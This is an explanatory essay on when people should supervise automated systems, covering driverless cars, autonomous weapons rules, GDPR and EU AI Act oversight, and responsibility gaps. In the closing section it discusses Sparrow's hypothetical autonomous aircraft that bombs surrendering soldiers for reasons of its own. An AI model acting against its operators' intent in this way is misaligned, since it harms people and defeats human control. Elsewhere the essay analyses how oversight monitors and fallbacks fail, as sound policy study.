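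An alarm therefore has a good chance of going off when there is a horse on the freeway, which looks like nothing in the training data, but is much less likely to go off in the case of the vanishing officer, because the scene looks ordinary.

Most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of ordinary scenes. Out of a million scenes, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 49,995, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. For each of the other 526, either a person has to respond or the car has to stop.

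### What people add to a machine's decisions

Even if the alarm works, the argument for human supervision holds only if the person does better than the algorithm. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on human-machine teams. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons.

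They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive figure means the combination did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
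| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with an AI's help, but when the AI was better than they were at the task, adding people usually made its results worse. One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the combination 69%. On the birds, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference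 on average.

These results are evidence against having a supervisor review everything. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. With deferral, the person sees only the cases that the machine hands over. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 is too uncertain to show whether dividing it is better.

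Whether supervision reduces errors can depend on which cases the person reviews. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that 1% of cases are unfamiliar. The machine gets 99% of familiar cases and 30% of unfamiliar ones right, while a person gets 90% and 60% right. The machine alone has an error rate of 1.69%, and the person alone 10.3%. If the machine hands over exactly the unfamiliar cases, the error rate falls to 1.39%. But if the person reviews every case and wrongly overrules just one in 200 of the machine's correct decisions on familiar cases, the error rate rises to about 1.88%, which is worse than the machine alone even though the person is twice as accurate on unfamiliar cases.

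The pattern has persisted with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). This loss looks larger than the one found in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap and the tasks differ, so it is weak evidence of a trend. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this too is only a correlation. The agents may also have missed or misread some papers.

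Peer-reviewed experiments also lag behind the technology, so many of these tested weaker models than today's. If AI alone has since improved more than people have, giving a person the final say is now likely to do harm on more tasks. However, researchers designed all these tasks in advance, so the averages are poor evidence about unforeseen emergencies, where defenders of supervision expect people to be most useful.

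### Improvisation

Their best examples come from aviation. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago, broke apart. The debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the plane's control surfaces. The designers had considered losing all three practically impossible, so the crew had no procedure for it.

The crew found they could roughly steer by giving one wing engine more power than the other. A DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger came forward and worked the throttles. About 44 minutes after the failure, they reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, where the plane hit the ground hard and broke up. More than 180 of the 296 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board had other pilots attempt the landing in a simulator and concluded that training crews to do it was not practical.

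No autopilot of the time could have done what that crew did. They understood why the plane normally responded to its controls, so they could look for another way to produce the same effect. They also had most of an hour, experienced colleagues to talk to, and a strong reason to pay attention. A remote employee with a few seconds to answer a request lacks these advantages.

NASA engineers later wrote a program that could also control an airliner using engine thrust alone, and in August 1995 it landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor. The human advantage in this case was being able to handle the problem the first time it occurred. It is less clear whether people still have that advantage over the latest AI, since GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people to learn most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

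People also fail in new situations, sometimes because they apply a lesson from familiar cases where it no longer holds, as algorithms do under distribution shift. In January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, and the pilots shut down the right engine, which was working. The captain had inferred from the smoke that the fault was on the right. British investigators found that this reasoning would have suited other aircraft he had flown, but the 737-400 had a different air supply. The shaking happened to ease after the shutdown, which seemed to confirm the decision. The damaged engine failed on the approach to the airport, and the plane crashed near the village of Kegworth, killing 47 of the 126 people on board.

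Accident counts cannot show which kind of case is more common, because investigators rarely study accidents that were prevented. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA pointed out in 2019 that airline pilots deal with some equipment malfunction on about one flight in five. Statistics on pilot error leave out nearly all of these. Many such malfunctions have a checklist, so they are little evidence of how well pilots improvise, but they do show how much good work accident reports can omit. Accident statistics also leave out the times a driverless car brakes for a child and avoids a collision.

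### Stopping, backups and simpler controllers

A supervisor who outperforms the failing algorithm may still be unnecessary if an automatic fallback does just as well. For a car, the usual fallback is to reach a minimal risk condition, such as being parked at the roadside, which does not require the car to interpret the unfamiliar situation.

Stopping is a good fallback if the system can do it in time, the stopped state is stable, and being stopped does not itself cause harm. On a quiet city street, a car usually meets all these conditions. On a freeway, it may stop in a lane where other cars are going 65 miles an hour. Stopping can also be harmful at low speed. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, who got out of a moving Waymo. The car braked hard but ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

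Moving to a safer place can also cause harm. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path by another car. The taxi stopped, misclassified the collision as a side impact, and then pulled over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A person who could see her would have told it to stay put.

An aircraft can't stop at the roadside as a car can, and has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Some light aircraft carry Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020. If the pilot collapses, Autoland selects an airport, broadcasts its planned landing by radio and lands the aircraft. But Autoland needs working controls, so it could not have saved Flight 232.

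Engineers therefore give aircraft redundancy, meaning spare components that can take over from failed ones. Suppose that three computers vote on each action, and each computer fails independently on one flight in 1,000. The vote goes wrong only if at least two fail together, which happens on about three flights in a million:

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

Now suppose that a tenth of each computer's failures have a cause that affects all three at once. The vote then fails on at least one flight in 10,000, more than 30 times as often. Flight 232 had three hydraulic systems, and one broken engine disabled them all. An unknown situation is a shared cause of this kind for computers that run the same software. Giving each computer different software helps, but the programs can still fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program and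 found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

Another approach is to pair the complex algorithm with a simple controller whose behaviour engineers can verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described such a design in 2001. The complex algorithm stays in charge as long as the simple controller could still recover safely, and the simple controller takes over just before it would lose that ability.

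For a car approaching an obstacle, the simple controller might just brake. At speed v, with a delay t before braking and a deceleration a, the car needs this distance to stop:

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance d is 50 metres. The complex software can control the vehicle without restriction while the obstacle is farther away than that, and the brakes come on at 50 metres.

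This design avoids much of the difficulty with confident mistakes because the monitor measures only a distance and a speed. It can work without detecting that the scene is unfamiliar or that the complex software is wrong. But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. On ice, a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared would increase the stopping distance to 210 metres. A sensor may also miss the obstacle, and the equation does not account for an officer's order.

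Simple controllers can also work in flight. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have had a system that serves as a fallback for the pilot. When the jet is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, rolls it upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars are the largest test so far of a system that relies on automatic fallbacks and remote advice instead of a driver. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Their injury crash rate was 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, which works out to roughly 180 crashes instead of about 1,020.

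Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with the US road safety regulator. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and traffic counts in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Both counts include crashes that were the other party's fault, and crashes into a Waymo that has stopped in the road. Police never learn of an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. The reduction would be about 74% without that adjustment, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

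An independent study supports the general result. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a research institute funded by US insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, with 1.28 per million miles against 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). It also had 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

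The comparison is limited because it uses the average driver, including drunk and exhausted ones, rather than an alert driver in a modern car. It also covers places with hardly any snow, and Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant one. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), MIT researcher Bryan Reimer also says that the constantly changing software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

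The analysis also leaves out the roads where California found Waymo to be an imminent hazard. The incidents behind that finding injured nobody, so they would not have counted as injury crashes even if those roads had been included. A system can have a good average safety record and still be dangerous in one kind of situation.

The record is strong evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo's service prevents injuries on the city streets where it operates. It is weaker evidence that the service needs no human help, because staff were answering the cars' requests throughout. Waymo describes remote assistance as part of the reason it could expand safely. To measure what the staff contribute, researchers would have to compare the same software on the same streets with and without their answers, letting the cars stop as a fallback when no answer came.

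## Decisions that law and policy reserve for humans

A law can require a human decision even where a machine makes fewer mistakes. The argument from reserved decisions assumes that such requirements exist. Some do, but many of the rules people cite are looser than they sound. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a US defence official says that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but the directive does not require this.

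### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The most recent public version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It applies to armed systems, but not to mines or cyber weapons. It classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target, meaning who identifies the particular object or group to attack.

| Category | Who selects the target | Human role after activation |
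|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | None required, but the weapon may attack only what the operator selected |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | An operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | None required |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates these categories with having a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The match is loose for semi-autonomous weapons because a person may approve an attack without being able to supervise it. For example, a homing missile counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose its target, even if nobody can call it back after launch.

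Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how the military uses it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target it found. A military could therefore remove the human approval by changing its procedures alone. The Israeli Harpy drone could arguably already select its own targets, enemy radars, in the early 1990s.

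Software that only suggests targets is harder to classify. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. If a person chose each target and a pilot dropped each bomb, no autonomous weapon was involved. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain of steps from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system.

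### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force.

The directive does not define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2018 US government white paper described the term as flexible because the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The Service says human judgment over the use of force means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it.

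The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons neither bans them nor requires a human in the loop to approve each attack. For example, a commander might confirm that a stretch of desert contains only enemy vehicles, then release a drone that will choose and attack targets there for the next hour. The commander may have exercised enough judgment to comply with the directive, even though nobody approves or watches the individual attacks. As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the US had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so.

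A fixed level of human control would be hard to justify, because a ship's crew under missile attack has much less time than planners choosing targets in a city and is less likely to hit civilians. But when the standard is undefined, it is difficult to show that anyone has broken it. The protection it gives then depends on the officials who apply it, and they work for the same department that is seeking the weapons.

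The directive's definition of a failure also includes failures caused by "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator.

These are military counterparts of the minimal risk condition and of deferral, and they have the same weakness, because they depend on the weapon detecting the problem. It can use a clock and a navigation system to detect that its time has run out or that it has strayed too far, but not that the soldiers in front of it are trying to surrender.

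### Two reviews and their exceptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

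Before development, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also require a preliminary legal review and plans for testing. Before the weapon enters service, they check that it has performed reliably in realistic tests, that trained operators understand its controls and can switch functions off, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does not work as intended. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or environment requires new reviews. This partly addresses the problem that test results for one version may not apply to the next.

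Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these reviews. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

The military wants machines to intercept missiles because an operator has so little time to approve each interception. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres per second and comes into view 25 kilometres away arrives in about 83 seconds. If ten arrive together, the operator has about eight seconds per missile, before subtracting the time the interceptors need. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire at all ten while the operator watches for mistakes, such as an airliner among the targets.

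These exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones. A base defence system that selected people as targets would still need both reviews, even if an operator supervised it.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, though the weapon's design must still allow appropriate human judgment. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the department must now notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, giving the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. They recommend requiring a further notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected, since it could otherwise continue for years unnoticed.

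### A tank formation that scatters

A weapon can move from one category to another during an attack. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. The drones are semi-autonomous because the operator has selected that formation. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover.

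A tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. That circle may also contain other tanks that the operator never saw.

If the drones or other sensors have followed each tank continuously since the approval, the drones can still attack the targets the operator selected. Otherwise, the drones have to identify which tanks belonged to the formation. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. Drones that attack any tank of the right model are selecting targets themselves, which makes them autonomous. The exemptions for defence do not cover this attack, so the brigade would need drones that had passed both senior reviews or received a waiver.

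The case is harder when a drone compares markings, positions and directions of travel and calculates a 90% chance that a tank came from the formation. The directive sets no threshold for such a match. Just Security calls on the Pentagon to clarify how narrowly an operator must define a target group. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original strike would be responsible if the drones' later actions violated the law of war.

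The most cautious design would return the decision to the operator, or break off the attack if the drones had lost radio contact. But an enemy could defeat a swarm designed this way by scattering, so commanders have a strong incentive to interpret the approval broadly.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. According to CSIS, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon must report any change to the defence committees in Congress within 30 days, but it does not have to tell the public.

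The memorandum does not specify whether the new directive should require more human judgment or less. It calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that people can control and that respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and a human on the loop could do both.

Other decisions suggest that speed has priority. Basumallik and colleagues report that in a January strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ranked moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan for the command to reach initial operational capability by October 2027. These decisions don't change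 the rules on human judgment, but they will increase the number of autonomous weapons those rules cover.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The June memorandum also limits who can act as a supervisor. The government must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system or prevent its use. A supplier that discovered a dangerous fault therefore could not switch the system off itself and would have to persuade the government to act.

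This clause followed a dispute with Anthropic. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Pentagon decided AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Anthropic challenged that designation in court.

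US law does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, so a contract that allows every lawful use also allows them. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but the department would not let a supplier's contract rule them out.

In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to power them. Anthropic did not argue that only a human may ever decide to kill. Its position is much closer to the argument from unknown situations than to the argument from reserved decisions, and a sufficiently reliable model could resolve its objection. The Pentagon insisted that the government, not a supplier, should have the authority to decide how the military uses its tools.

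### Congress and nuclear weapons

Congress may write parts of the directive into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds more specific requirements. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and record how they selected targets. The draft also includes the senior reviews and a register of failures and near misses. It incorporates much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly that aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision.

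Read strictly, a requirement for a way to intervene would rule out weapons that operate without radio contact. But one of the main reasons for building autonomous weapons is that they can keep fighting when the enemy jams communications. The committee probably did not intend to rule out such weapons, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The House Armed Services Committee's less detailed version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, including procedures to identify who authorizes, supervises and ends each use of force. Both versions may change before anything becomes law. Senators withdrew a motion to take up their bill on 23 July, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

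The Senate draft is much stricter about nuclear weapons, categorically prohibiting the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the US to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

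The 2022 policy is broader than the Senate draft's ban on AI making launch decisions because it also covers the information that reaches the president. Under the Senate draft, AI could still help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The draft also would not by itself prevent AI from judging whether an attack was under way.

Judging whether a warning is real can matter as much as deciding whether to launch. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that several American missiles were in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly concluded that it was a false alarm and told his superiors. Petrov had no authority to launch, so a rule that reserved only the launch decision for humans would have allowed software to take his place.

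### The talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the general law of war applies to them. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Since 2014, states have discussed whether to add rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

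A week-long conference in Geneva ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. Participants did not commit to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026.

Before the meeting, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Forty-two states had called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That phrase is also open to interpretation, but "control" suggests a more active role than "judgment", which a commander can exercise before launching the weapon.

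Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, as well as any that target people. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, area, duration and scale, and people would have to be able to supervise them and intervene. Under this proposal, a system that shoots down missiles could remain legal, but even a highly accurate system that selects and shoots soldiers would be banned.

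The United States does not support a ban on autonomous weapons. In a white paper from March 2018, it argued that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives more accurate and less risky for civilians. If that is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But accuracy in tests is weak evidence of accuracy on a battlefield where the enemy is trying to deceive the weapon, and some people object to machines selecting human targets no matter how accurate they are.

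In working papers for the talks, Russia has argued that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own means of control. In late 2025, both countries voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons that more than 150 states supported. After the Geneva conference, activists accused both of blocking stronger language, though advocacy groups blamed Russia in particular for the lack of progress over the years.

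The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties, and they probably wouldn't join one on autonomous weapons either.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

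European law reserves some civilian decisions for people. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Examples in the preamble include automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention.

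The right has three exceptions. An organization may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, must meet stricter conditions.

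Suppose a bank validly relies on the contract exception and its software refuses 1,000 loan applications. If 50 applicants ask for human intervention, staff have to look at those 50 cases, and the other 950 refusals stand without anyone having seen them. The exception replaces a human decision with a right of appeal. This may be a sensible use of the bank's staff, but it helps only applicants who know about the right and use it.

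Outside the exceptions, much depends on the word "solely", because an employee who looks briefly at the software's recommendation and clicks "refuse" has taken some part in the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered a related problem in its 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA.

Some lawmakers want to loosen the GDPR's limits on automated decisions. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but a 2025 act allows organizations to automate most significant decisions that don't involve sensitive data, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

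### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected by a decision, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act places duties on the developer. It applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps officials examine asylum claims. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

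- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

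Most of these abilities belong to a supervisor in the narrow sense. Article 14 does not generally require the supervisor to approve each decision, so a human on the loop can be enough.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. These authorities are likely to be among the main users of such systems.

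Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply were not ready.

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as autonomous weapons. Cars, including driverless taxis, have their own approval rules, and Article 14 does not apply to them directly. As of December 2026, developers of the systems that Article 14 does cover do not have to comply yet.

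### Prescriptions by AI

In the United States, a prescription normally requires a licensed clinician, but Utah lets companies test exceptions under agreements with the state. One hypothetical agreement would let an AI issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, with human oversight decreasing in stages.

For the first 100 patients, a physician would approve every prescription. For the next 400, the AI would prescribe first and a physician would review the decision afterwards. After that, a physician would check only a weekly sample. The AI could choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

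The calculation for test miles applies here too. If a physician finds no serious mistakes in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence. After 500 cases without a serious mistake, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. If the AI harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients was harmed.

This may be acceptable for acne creams, because most mistakes would be mild and easy to correct. The same 500 cases would be far too few for a drug where a single mistake could be fatal. Keeping the list of treatments short would therefore improve safety at least as much as the physician's checks.

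A pilot of this kind uses the physician's approval to test the AI and sets in advance when that approval will no longer be needed. If a state believed that only humans should prescribe, good results from 500 patients would not be a reason to delegate prescribing to an AI.

### Which requirements are firm

The rule against letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons is in substance the firmest of these rules, because it specifies one act that a human must perform. It also has the widest support among rival powers. Such decisions are too rare for a machine to build a track record, and a mistake could kill millions of people. But the US commitment is only a policy, which a president could change unless Congress writes it into law. The requirement that two people confirm a biometric match is about as precise, but it has wide exemptions and is not yet in force.

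The Pentagon's requirement of appropriate human judgment covers far more decisions and is much vaguer. The two senior reviews are the firm part of the directive, because an official can check whether a weapon has the necessary signatures even if nobody can define how much judgment is appropriate. "Meaningful human control" has no comparable procedure, and after the Geneva talks it will not become a binding international standard before 2028 unless its supporters negotiate a separate treaty.

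Regulators can fine companies up to 4% of their worldwide annual turnover for violating Article 22 of the GDPR, but its exceptions allow many automated decisions, and the European Commission wants to widen one of them. Britain and Utah have most clearly relaxed their rules, Britain on automated decisions and Utah on prescribing. The EU has delayed its oversight requirements but not abandoned them. In the United States, the Senate's draft would strengthen human supervision of weapons, and the effect of the directive's revision is still unknown.

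The argument for reserving decisions for humans depends on there being decisions that should stay with a person however well a machine performs. Lawmakers who relax a requirement for human involvement because a machine has performed well were instead treating the human as a safeguard against error. Current rules contain few clear examples of reserved decisions apart from the use of nuclear weapons. People who want more of them usually appeal to human dignity or to the danger of a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

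## The moral arguments for keeping some decisions human

Suppose years of use have proved that an army's autonomous weapon kills half as many civilians as human crews do on the same missions. If people should supervise machines only to prevent mistakes, the army should use this weapon and stop its officers from interfering with it.

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed three reasons why a person should decide anyway: nobody could fairly be held responsible for the weapon's killings, being killed by a machine violates the victim's dignity, and deciding to kill takes a kind of judgment that machines lack.

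### Arkin's case for armed robots

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers. In a 2013 report to the United Nations, Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, doubted that machines should have the power to kill, but he set out the case for autonomous weapons. Robots would not act out of revenge, panic or fear, and they would not rape. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to survive, but a robot can go closer and fire only if the stranger fires first. It can also record everything it does, which would help investigators.

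Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", which *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) describes as software that translates the laws of war into constraints and blocks any attack that would break them. Supporters of armed robots would judge them against the soldiers they replace rather than against a standard of perfection. Heyns noted that if robots did better than soldiers, armies might have a legal duty to use them, much as some human rights groups have said that armies should use precision bombs where they have them.

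Critics doubt that robots could do better. A robot would have to recognize that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, and tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in ordinary clothes. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, point out that Arkin himself listed "daunting problems" that engineers would have to solve first. They also cite experiments from the 2010s in which changes too small for people to notice made one neural network label a school bus an ostrich and another mistake a model turtle for a rifle. By assumption, the weapon in the thought experiment has overcome such problems.

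An army that risks no soldiers may go to war more readily, whatever its autonomous weapons' record of sparing civilians. Heyns warned that total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. If a weapon halves civilian deaths in each war, the gain disappears once its owner fights twice as many wars. A better weapon could make this problem worse by making war seem more acceptable. But the same worry applies to remotely piloted drones, so it is not a reason for a person rather than a machine to choose the targets.

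### Responsibility for a machine's killings

The argument from responsibility has three premises:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it typically causes.
2. A person can fairly answer for a death only if they had enough control over what caused it.
3. Nobody has enough control over a weapon that learns and chooses its own targets.

The second and third premises apply to learning machines in general. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that a person has control only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so it transfers control, and with it responsibility, from the manufacturer to the operator. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold no longer does only what the manual describes.

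Matthias imagined an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, leading to a missed meeting that proves expensive. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias thought society could not do without such machines, so instead of banning them, he wanted law and morality to find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

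Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, added the first premise and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft does this for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because of a targeting error. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

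Sparrow considered who could stand trial instead. The programmers may have warned the army of the risk and could not foresee what the system would learn, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander sent the aircraft but did not choose this target. Trying the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer, because it could not otherwise be punished. And if it could suffer as people do, sending it to war would be as serious as sending a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

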